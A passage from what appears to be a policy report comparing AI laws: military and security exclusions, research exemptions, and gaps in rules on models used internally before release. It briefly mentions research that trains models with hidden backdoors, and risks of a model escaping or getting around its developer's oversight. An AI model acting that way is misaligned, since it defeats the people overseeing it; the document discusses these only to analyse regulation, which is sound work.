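Negotiators also weakened the review provision. Under the second revision, the Assembly "shall" review both bodies during its 2027–28 session. The third revision, which also made the exclusion explicit, changed this to "may" consider whether to continue their terms of reference, and later revisions kept the change.

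### National laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Chambers' *A New Era for AI* explains that the Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or security, but only if a presidential decree designates them. The table compares the Act with three other national laws and a Brazilian bill.

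| Law or bill | What it excludes | Reason in the text | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI developed and used exclusively for national defence or security, as designated by presidential decree | None | Enacted January 2025, in force January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | No military exclusion | Not applicable | Passed May 2025 |
| Italy, Law 132 | National security activities, and defence activities of the armed forces | None, though these activities must respect constitutional rights | September 2025 |
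| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | AI activities solely for defence, security or state cryptography | None | Passed December 2025, in force March 2026 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 | AI developed and used solely for national defence | None | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 |

None of the four texts with an exclusion gives a reason for it. That is weak evidence of expedience, because statutes often give no reasons. The differences between the texts are more informative. Brazil's senators excluded defence but not national security in general, so the intelligence services would have to rely on some other exception. Japan's law is the only one of the five without an exclusion, and it describes AI as important for national security. But it is mainly a law to promote AI and imposes few duties, so the defence ministry had little to be exempted from.

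The Korean exclusion is the best documented. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was added late. Members of parliament had proposed 19 AI bills, which a committee merged after only two meetings of its review subcommittee, and the exclusion appeared in the merged version. Chang and colleagues write that the National Intelligence Service had requested it. They are digital rights campaigners who opposed the clause, and they cite no document for the request, but such a request from an intelligence agency would be unsurprising.

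The clause reached parliament's judiciary committee on 17 December 2024, two weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol briefly imposed martial law. Kim Yong-min, an opposition member, objected that leaving the details to a presidential decree amounted to "broadly excluding everything". He pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the crisis and asked whether the exclusion could permit using AI for such tracking. He also suggested classing defence AI as "high-impact", the category with the strictest duties.

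The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that this was a basic law and that parliament could pass separate legislation on defence if necessary, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. He did not argue that military AI needed no rules. The committee approved the bill that day. Chang and colleagues thought parliament should have applied the general rules to defence from the start and replaced them with special ones later, so that any delay would have left the general rules in force instead of none.

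Five days after the act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the two largest parties proposed a separate law on defence AI. They wrote that the AI Basic Act's exclusion of defence left no legal basis for systematically managing the safety of such systems, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). 박's *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the presidential AI strategy committee was still promising to support the law's early passage. On 6 November the committee adopted a general policy of amending existing laws before writing new ones, but made an exception for defence and security. The Seoul daily 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) described these fields as gaps for separate legislation to fill.

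This is close to the opposite of hardening, because the minister presented the exclusion as something to deal with later, and Korean officials and lawmakers still treat it as a gap. But nearly two years after his answer, parliament does not appear to have passed the promised law. The January bill is also about national defence, so even if it passes, the intelligence service that reportedly asked for the exclusion may remain outside both laws.

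### A separate track for military AI

Governments can reply that they moved military AI to other forums rather than abandoning it. South Korea, for example, excluded defence at home but co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with the Netherlands in The Hague in February 2023. Sixty countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, endorsed a call for responsible development and use, according to *China, US and Other Nations Want Limits on Military AI*.

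The United States launched its own, more specific political declaration at the same summit, and dozens of countries later endorsed it. Those countries commit to testing military AI rigorously, having senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments resemble the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they cover military AI in general, including software that only advises commanders.

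The third part of this track is at the UN General Assembly, which adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, from design onwards. The long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons continue separately.

None of these documents is legally binding. A country that endorses the political declaration and then fields an untested system has broken a promise but no law, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The law of armed conflict and human rights law still bind armies, as they did before. The military track has so far produced no equivalent of the AI Act's documentation duties or the Council of Europe convention's remedies, and its UN resolutions have not created an independent scientific panel.

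Support for it has also weakened among the major military powers. China did not endorse the document from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. At the UN, the First Committee approved a new resolution on military AI on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia opposed both this resolution and a second one on AI and nuclear weapons. The United States had voted for the 2024 version of the military AI resolution.

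The case for separate tracks is strongest for weapons. Diplomats who specialise in arms control know the law of armed conflict, and armies are more likely to talk frankly in a forum made for them. An attempt to write one set of rules for both missiles and hiring software might have produced nothing. Paul Scharre feared the same outcome if the Pentagon's directive included cyber operations.

However, the two tracks do not fully cover general-purpose models. The civilian UN resolutions exclude military AI, and the UN General Assembly added a statement to its military resolution that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". A company that trains a general-purpose model has no military purpose until an army becomes a customer. By then the company has made most of the decisions that affect the model's reliability, such as what data to use and which dangerous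 abilities to test for. Officials on the civilian track can discuss those decisions but not their military consequences, while officials on the military track start from the finished product.

Neither track covers intelligence services well. A spy agency that uses AI to choose whom to watch is not fighting a war, so forums on military AI have little reason to discuss it. National laws in South Korea, Italy and Vietnam exclude such agencies along with the army, and the Council of Europe's convention lets governments do the same. The reply that military AI is now discussed elsewhere therefore mostly doesn't apply to them.

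### Copying or independent choice?

Governments kept defence out of international agreements long before AI. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 lets countries depart from its trade rules to protect their "essential security interests", and the Council of Europe's Statute of 1949 excludes national defence from the organisation's scope. Diplomats might therefore have excluded defence from an AI treaty out of habit, even if they had never read the AI Act. However, states can cover both military and civilian uses of a technology in one treaty when they want to. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans military use of toxic chemicals and also provides for inspections of civilian factories, because the same substances serve both purposes.

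There is little evidence that national laws copied the exclusion from one another. The Korean act and the AI Act both limit their exclusions to systems with only a defence or security purpose, a similarity NYCU has noted, and Korean drafters had certainly studied the European law. But if the National Intelligence Service asked for the clause, as Chang and colleagues report, the main cause was domestic and the AI Act at most supplied the wording.

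The Korean act may have influenced Vietnam's law. The legal journal Pháp luật và Phát triển published a detailed summary of the act in October 2025, two months before Vietnam's National Assembly passed its own law. Vietnamese lawyers could therefore have known the Korean model, though this doesn't show that the drafters used it. Vietnam's exclusion also covers state cryptography, which the Korean one doesn't mention. The American list of 1981 includes cryptology, but nothing suggests that Vietnam's drafters consulted it. Vietnam has had a separate law on state cryptography since 2011, which is enough to explain why the exclusion covers it.

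At the UN, by contrast, diplomats clearly copied the phrase from the March 2024 resolution into the Global Digital Compact and then into the terms of the panel and the dialogue, whose drafts cited both earlier texts. They favour "agreed language", wording that every government has already accepted, because reusing it avoids another negotiation. Whoever asked for the exclusion in 2025 could point to two precedents and did not need to explain why military AI was unsuitable for scientific review. The 2025 terms will be a third precedent when the Assembly reconsiders the two bodies in 2027–28.

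## 2021 to 2026: exemptions for research and development

The Slovenian draft that added national security to the AI Act's exclusions in November 2021 also excluded most research. The case for excluding research is stronger than for many other excluded fields, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom. China and the state of New York also exempt research, but China's exemption depends on whether the public can use the system, and New York's depends on who does the research.

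### Two exemptions in the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they are built and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a model developed by Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, as one used purely for scientific experiments. If this is correct, its developers have no obligations under the Act for as long as they use it only for that purpose.

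Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model from the Act until a developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion applies whatever the purpose of the work, so a company building a hiring tool to sell is as exempt at this stage as a university. For high-risk products that reach the market, the exemption mostly postpones scrutiny, because the company must then document how it trained and tested the system. The Act doesn't require anyone to examine work on products that never get that far.

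### Who asked for them

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no general exemption for research. In a passage about its ban on manipulative AI, it said only that legitimate research on such systems "should not be stifled" as long as the research did not risk harming people, according to Research Professional News' *European Parliament committees demand public funding and other EU support for research*.

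The Slovenian text, which the Council of the EU circulated on 29 November 2021, went much further. It added one paragraph excluding purely scientific systems and another protecting research and development generally, "in so far as" the work did not lead to a product. A new recital cited respect for the "freedom of science" as a reason. Neither paragraph kept the Commission's condition about harm to people. The presidency's progress report called the change a clarification, the same word it used for national security. The published documents don't show which governments had asked for the change, though telecoms ministers had complained in October about the Act's administrative burden, especially on small companies.

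Universities also lobbied, but their best-documented requests came after this draft. The Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities responded to the progress report with a statement that Jagiellonian University republished. The Guild did not want the Act's bans to stop research, and it objected to requiring researchers to prove compliance when they applied for EU funding.

Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) wanted a total exemption, and its policy officer Susan Hommerson went to the European Parliament in February 2023 to ask for one. In TU/e's *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI* (2023), she objected that the draft did not exempt research that ended up in a product. Her colleague Wim Nuijten said this was "exactly the kind of research we do". Hommerson accepted that a university has the same responsibility as a company for what it develops, but thought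 the same rules would be far too onerous. Her argument therefore concerned product development more than pure science.

The Council kept its exclusion in December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Parliament added its own version in June 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members did so to boost innovation and support small firms. Parliament's text would also have let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent abuse of the exemption, but the final Act omits that power.

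Eindhoven largely got what it wanted in the final wording. Recital 25 states that the Act should not apply to product-oriented research before release, and it mentions supporting innovation before the freedom of science. Both reasons are more than ways to get a text finished, so the exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) look more principled than expedient. But scientific freedom mainly supports Article 2(6), while the broader Article 2(8) depends more on the claim that early rules would cost too much.

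### Why field trials stayed inside the rules

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit that Parliament had included in its June 2023 position. The limit follows from one of the better arguments for exempting research, that a laboratory experiment affects few outsiders. That argument no longer applies once a developer tries a system on actual patients or job applicants.

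The negotiators did not impose every product rule on such trials. In January 2024, the Council of the EU listed special safeguards for trials of high-risk systems. A regulator must approve the trial and can inspect it, the trial can last only a limited time, and people affected can ask the developer to delete their data. This suggests that the EU could regulate research without treating laboratories as manufacturers.

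The limit on field trials appears only in Article 2(8), so a university could argue that Article 2(6) still exempts its trial because the system exists only for scientific research. The argument is weak if the system also serves a practical purpose for the people in the trial. A program that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients is part of those patients' care, even if its developers only want data.

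### Freedom of science, and its limits

The case for exempting science is strong where researchers deliberately build flawed systems. Pistillo describes experiments in which researchers train a model to have a hidden "backdoor", a trigger that makes it misbehave, and then check whether safety training removes it. A rule that required every model to be accurate and robust would make such work harder for no benefit. An official with power to approve experiments in advance could also delay research that embarrassed a government or a large company.

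But scientific freedom has not stopped the EU from regulating other laboratories. Scientists who work with genetically modified microorganisms must assess the risks and notify the authorities, even at universities. In chemicals law, the closest parallel that Pistillo found, scientific research is exempt from some duties only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Article 2(6) has no size limit and doesn't mention controlled conditions. The recital calls for recognised ethical standards, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

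Pistillo suggests using scale and purpose to separate scientific research from product research. He concedes that scale is an awkward test, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and purely scientific. Purpose is also an awkward test, because the EU's data protection law counts applied and privately funded work as scientific research, and a company could argue that the AI Act should do the same.

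Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, criticised the exemption while the Act was still a proposal. Aalborg University's *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), an announcement of a seminar on her paper, summarises her argument. Colonna argued that the proposal ignored how modern research often involves several disciplines and a mixture of public and private bodies. In her view, this invited regulatory arbitrage, because public or private bodies could arrange their activities to fall under the exemption and avoid the Act's duties.

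The wording of Article 2(6) partly addresses this problem. It exempts only systems built specifically for science and for no other purpose, so other AI systems used in research remain covered. The University of Girona accordingly tells its researchers in *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* that tools already on the market are not exempt. A company would struggle to claim the exemption for its ordinary commercial model just because a professor also uses it.

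A company hardly needs to present its laboratory work as research, though, because Article 2(8) already explicitly exempts product development. Colonna's worry matters more once a system is in use. A hospital and a supplier could run a diagnostic program on patients for years as a "research project" while the supplier collected what it needed for the commercial version.

Other critics think the exemptions protect too little research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the drafters did not account for how often AI researchers publish their work on platforms such as GitHub alongside their papers. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for a major AI conference, warns that the Act's duties may apply to researchers far more often than they realise. If uploading a model counts as releasing it, Article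 2(8) stops applying. Article 2(6) may not help either, because anyone can download the model for non-scientific purposes.

A researcher who publishes under an open licence may still qualify for the Act's separate, limited open-source exemption. Even so, it is a little perverse that a company keeping its experiments secret has a clearer exemption than an academic who lets others check the work.

### China exempts whatever the public cannot use

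The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. They applied to those who researched, developed or used generative AI products and served the public in mainland China. That wording left some doubt about whether the measures covered a laboratory that offered no public service.

The final measures, in force since 15 August 2023, clarified their scope. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public, and expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. This exclusion is broader than the EU's research exemptions because it also covers ordinary internal use, such as an employer using its own model to write staff appraisals.

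Officials described the measures as giving equal weight to development and security. They don't appear to have given a separate reason for narrowing the scope. Six other government bodies, including the ministries for science, education and industry, joined the internet regulator in issuing the final text. Those ministries had reasons to promote AI research, so they may have asked for the change, but the only evidence for this is the order of events. The change could also have been principled, since the measures deal largely with what the public reads and sees, and a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use doesn't spread content to the public.

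China's later rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, apply to online service providers that the earlier rules already cover, so they broadly kept the existing boundary. But the government also regulates research separately, through ethics review rules that have covered science and technology research at universities and companies since December 2023. Outside experts must conduct a second review of some kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. A laboratory that the generative AI measures don't cover may therefore still need approval for an experiment.

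### New York exempts academic research

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is aimed at developers of the largest AI models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. Under that version, if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner took on the duties, so a company could not buy a university's model outright and keep the exemption.

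The bill contains no stated reason for the exemption. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, said at the time that he had designed the bill to avoid chilling innovation among start-ups and academic researchers. Critics had said that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would do just that. This suggests a political motive as well as a principled one, since exempting universities removed a group of likely opponents.

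The exemption for universities probably did little to reduce safety in 2025, because no university was known to have trained a model large enough for the act to cover. Amendments then replaced the act's threshold for spending on computing power with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Columbia and New York University each take in several billion dollars a year, so if either trained such a model, only the exemption would keep it outside the act.

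New York's universities can still fall under European law, because the AI Act affects American institutions with research collaborations in Europe (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2025).

### One experiment in two laboratories

Suppose a large company trains a very capable language model and gives a university a copy. Each then trains its copy to take over the controls of a simulated water plant, as a step toward defending a real one. The university wants to publish a paper, and the company wants to sell a security product. A thief could steal the altered model from either laboratory and use it against a working plant.

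The table shows the obligations each would have if it worked in the EU, China or New York, assuming that New York's act and the EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems are already in force.

| Law and stage | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, simulated plant | No duties | No duties |
| EU AI Act, trial at a working plant | Approval, a time limit and possible inspections, unless science is still the system's only purpose | Approval, a time limit and possible inspections |
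| China's generative AI measures | No duties | No duties until it offers a service to the public |
| China's ethics review rules | Review, probably with a second look by outside experts | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duties for academic research | A published safety framework, and a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident |

The EU and China treat the two laboratories alike before release, which makes sense because the danger is the same. New York treats them differently, although the university may well have weaker security. The company trained the original model and knows far more about it, which is a reason to give the university fewer duties but doesn't explain why the university need not report a serious accident.

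### How far the exemptions have hardened

The research exemptions in the AI Act seem to have survived the 2026 amendments unchanged. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) lists AI literacy, conformity assessment, sandboxes (supervised test environments) and duties for high-risk systems among the subjects that negotiators reopened. Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* reports that they also worked on safeguards for real-life testing. They therefore reconsidered the boundary of the exemptions but, as far as the public record shows, did not debate the exemptions themselves. This is only weak evidence of hardening, because the Act was passed so recently.

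Some evidence suggests copying in Europe. The Council of Europe's AI convention, like the AI Act, leaves out much research, and its drafters had consulted the Act. China and New York wrote such different clauses that they more likely chose them independently, though China did reuse its own exemption in its labelling rules.

The EU's justification shifted from scientific freedom towards innovation, but only before the Act became law, so it doesn't count as new.

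Some industries are beginning to have a stake in the exemption. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, expected it to cover companies that use AI to discover and develop medicines, according to Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules*. On that reading, commercial drug development counts as science, although the European Medicines Agency would still oversee it. But drug companies existed long before the exemption, so this is weak evidence that it is hardening into a lasting category.

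### Research and product in 2026

The line between research and product works reasonably well for medical devices. Most of the harm from a device occurs when doctors use it on patients, which they normally can't do until someone supplies it. The line fits less well with how companies now develop general-purpose models, because a model can have dangerous abilities as soon as training ends, whether or not its developer ever sells it.

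Research results also pass quickly into products. In Pistillo's example, an AI system devises and tests a new way for models to learn, and a company then adopts the method for its next generation of models. The experiment might have looked like pure science when it began. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, has already made the company's data centres and the training of Gemini itself more efficient. It is hard to say when such a system stops being an experiment, and the answer partly depends on how the law treats models used inside a company.

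The rule on real-world testing could cover some of these risks, since an AI agent with internet access can affect strangers during a test. But the special safeguards for real-world tests were written for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or running a water supply. A developer testing a general-purpose agent for no particular job could lose the research exemption and still have no regulator to ask for approval.

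## 2023 to 2026: rules that begin at release, and models used inside the company

Many AI rules begin to apply when a developer releases a model to other people. Before then, the developer's staff may be using the model to write software, screen job applicants or design the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment, and it can last for months or indefinitely. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

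Internal deployment is left out mostly because duties start at release. Few drafters wrote a clause to exclude it. If duties under the imaginary AI Testing Act started at release, the rule would resemble the computing threshold in clause 2 for models that go on sale, since they eventually come under the Act. For a model that the company never sells, the rule would have the same effect as a scope exclusion. Such a gap might harden more easily than a written exclusion, because nobody notices it, or less easily, because there is no clause to repeal.

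### Why product law starts at the sale

Until a factory sells a kettle, a fault in it can hurt only the people in the factory, and workplace safety law already protects them. After the sale, the fault can hurt buyers, who have no way to check the wiring. Inspectors can also test a finished design once the kettle is on sale, whereas a prototype may still change. Much of the EU's product law also exists to let goods cross borders within the single market, so it applies when goods enter that market.

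Product law sometimes covers things that nobody sells. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, explains that laws covering "putting into service" apply to a product's first use in the EU. Under EU machinery law, a factory that builds a press for its own workers must ensure that the press meets the safety requirements before they use it.

The AI Act grew out of this tradition. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems, which people buy for a purpose much as they buy machines. The rules on general-purpose AI models were a late addition that "nearly derailed the whole process", according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The negotiators probably wrote these rules in the vocabulary they already had, without much thought about models that stay inside a company.

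Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to three assumptions that AI laws inherited from product law: that development and deployment happen at different times, that risks come from use by outsiders, and that duties should start when a product enters the market. A model that helps to build its successor fits none of these assumptions well. It is in daily use while still under development, and it may affect the public through a different model a year later.

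Rules could also begin before release. Until President Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report on the training of the largest models, whether or not they had released anything.

### Two triggers in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can perform a wide range of tasks. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface, software tools and permission to run code. Chatbots and coding agents are systems.

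Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definitions make this difference matter:

- *Placing on the market* means supplying a system or model for the first time "on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

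A company that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants in Paris has therefore put a system into service. The Act fairly clearly covers such internal use of systems in the EU. But a coding agent that speeds up AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so treating it as a system adds few duties. The duties that would matter most apply to the model, such as assessing whether it could help an attacker or escape its developer's control.

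Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and then sells the system or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, does not allow this exception for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. It reads the exception together with the next sentence of the recital, which states that these models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Read alone, the exception seems to cover a company's research assistant, but nearly all the models that leading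 developers use for their own research would be in the systemic-risk category.

But the Commission's answers do not bind courts, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. A company could argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, and that none apply to an unreleased model.

Developers may be able to avoid the Act more easily by keeping internal use outside the EU. A company's own use counts under the Act only if it takes place in the EU, and most leading developers are American. If only staff in San Francisco use a new model until release day, the company has arguably neither put it into service in the EU nor placed it on the EU market before then. Pistillo concedes that nobody knows how courts will interpret the Act's geographical terms.

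### Pistillo's arguments for and against coverage

Pistillo wrote his memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The organisation's summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment, although the memorandum leans towards the view that it does.

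His most direct argument relies on the words "own use". He also argues that internal use could count as placing on the market, because a "commercial activity" need not involve a sale. The Act includes free supply, and the EU's deforestation law applies the same phrase to goods that a trader uses in its own business. He admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the two triggers.

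Under Article 2, the Act also applies to any organisation in the EU that uses an AI system under its own authority, whether that is a customer or the developer's own Dublin office. It applies to foreign companies too if people in the EU use a system's output. If a developer ran a research agent in California and sent the results to colleagues in Paris, the agent would fall under the Act. Slaughter and May warn that the rule on output is so broad it could cover a single AI-generated post from abroad that someone shares in the EU. A court with the same worry might read it narrowly. Both provisions mention systems but not models, so a lawyer who relies on them still needs Recital 97 to argue that the Act covers the model.

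The main argument that the Act does not cover models used inside a company comes from the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models. Lawyers ordinarily treat such a difference as deliberate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a model on its own. A model needs access to code, data and computing power to run experiments, and a company that provides these has built a system. Under Recital 97, putting that system into service brings the model under the Act too. He adds that the opposite reading would oddly cover a company's less capable internal systems but not its strongest models. In a footnote, he allows that this result might suit a law that gives model providers lighter duties anyway. He considers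 the Act's research exemptions too narrow to cover a model that staff use for commercial development.

His argument about systems is probably right for staff in the EU, and the Commission's reading of Recital 97 supports it for the most capable models. The argument does little about a model that stays in San Francisco. The Act's enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026, but no public decision seems to have tested the argument yet.

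### What the EU asks for before release

Some duties for models that will reach the EU market begin before release. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The developer may know this before training ends.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further for developers who sign it. They agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk and requires developers to describe how they have used a model to build, oversee or evaluate other models.

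Pistillo reports that the Commission's guidelines on these rules also give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. This presumably refers to processes that the exception in Recital 97 does not cover.

Kwon and Casper point out two limits of the Code. It applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it cannot settle whether an internal model is covered. Developers also don't have to submit the detailed Model Report, which includes evaluation results, until they place a model on the market. Before then, regulators mainly see the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Although developers must manage risks from the start, regulators may therefore have to wait until release to find out how well they did so.

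### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its Code with the California and New York laws and with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

They found that the scope of all four was unclear for internal use. The federal bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the request without breaking the ban.

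The rules also tend to require assessments at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important. The company may also have made several variants with different abilities. Under the EU and state rules, the company itself largely decides when a change is big enough to report.

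Finally, regulators lack information about internal models, which produce none of the complaints, press coverage and outside research that a released model does even if its developer discloses nothing. Regulators may have the power to demand documents, but they first have to know that the model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site.

The lack of information is probably the most serious of these problems, because a clearer definition of deployment would not help a regulator who does not know the model exists. But the comparison dates from January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, and the states have since made some progress towards outside checks.

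### California, New York and Illinois add internal use

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, still ties some requirements to a model's release. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. The law defines deployment as making a model "available to a third party", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

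Other duties explicitly cover internal use. They apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it handles "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safety measures before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

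These words plainly cover a model that never leaves the company, but the duties are modest. A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company writes its own framework, and the law holds it to that framework without setting a minimum standard. The company must also send a summary of "any assessment", so a company with a thin assessment has little to send. The law doesn't define "extensively" either, as Kwon and Casper observe.

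The legislature weakened the provision shortly before passing it. An earlier version would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. Amendments in September 2025 replaced this with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still called quarterly reporting unnecessary. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did.

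New York then rewrote its RAISE Act on the Californian model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, after negotiating changes, and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same phrases about internal use as California's law. But it requires a framework "in detail", and a company needs the regulator's agreement to report less often than quarterly.

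New York also added a duty that does not depend on how deployment is defined. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. "Operate", in its ordinary sense, covers internal use. The statement identifies the company and its owners but need not list its models. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

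Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two laws. The Act repeats the internal-use wording and restores the idea that California had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the section that contains the internal-use duties, and the auditor may see unredacted documents. The auditor will check whether the company kept its published promises about internal models, but cannot fail it for promising too little.

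Although the three states narrowed one gap, they all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. California added this exclusion in the same September 2025 amendments, and New York and Illinois kept the wording. The states have a principled reason for it, since they generally cannot regulate federal operations. But the clause also lets a private developer leave the risks of lawful military use of its model out of its framework, even while it examines the risks of its own engineers' use.

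### A model trained in January and released in August

Suppose a large developer trains its first frontier model in January 2028, lets its staff use it from February and releases it worldwide in August. Its offices in California, New York, Chicago and Dublin all take part from the start, and it has signed the EU's Code. By 2028 the main duties in all four places will be in force.

| Law | January: training | February: internal use | August: release |
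|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | **First duty:** notice to the Commission, and risk assessment during development | Arguably all duties for general-purpose models, because Dublin staff use it | All duties for general-purpose models, including a full Model Report |
| California, SB 53 | **First duty:** a published safety framework, including security for unreleased models | A summary of any internal-use assessment, normally within three months | A public transparency report |
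| New York, RAISE Act | **First duty:** a disclosure statement before work begins, and a framework | The same kind of summary | A public transparency report |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | **First duty:** a disclosure statement before work begins, and a framework | The same kind of summary | A public transparency report |

Every law imposes some duty in January, so none applies only from release. But most of these duties concern the company's procedures. Unless the EU's disputed February duties apply, regulators may receive no information about what this model can do until the first summaries arrive, perhaps in May. The public may have to wait until August.

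Dates and places also matter. In 2026 the same company would have had no duties under the New York and Illinois laws. If its New York office had no part in the work before release, its duties under New York law would begin in August. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand the model's weights in January if it knew about the model.

### How companies use their internal models

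Leading developers were already relying heavily on their own models in 2025. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who reported that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code and said that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Writing code is only part of research, so the 90% figure does not measure how much of the research Claude was doing. Even so, Anthropic was routinely using its models to do internal work, a use that the drafters of the AI Act had little reason to consider.

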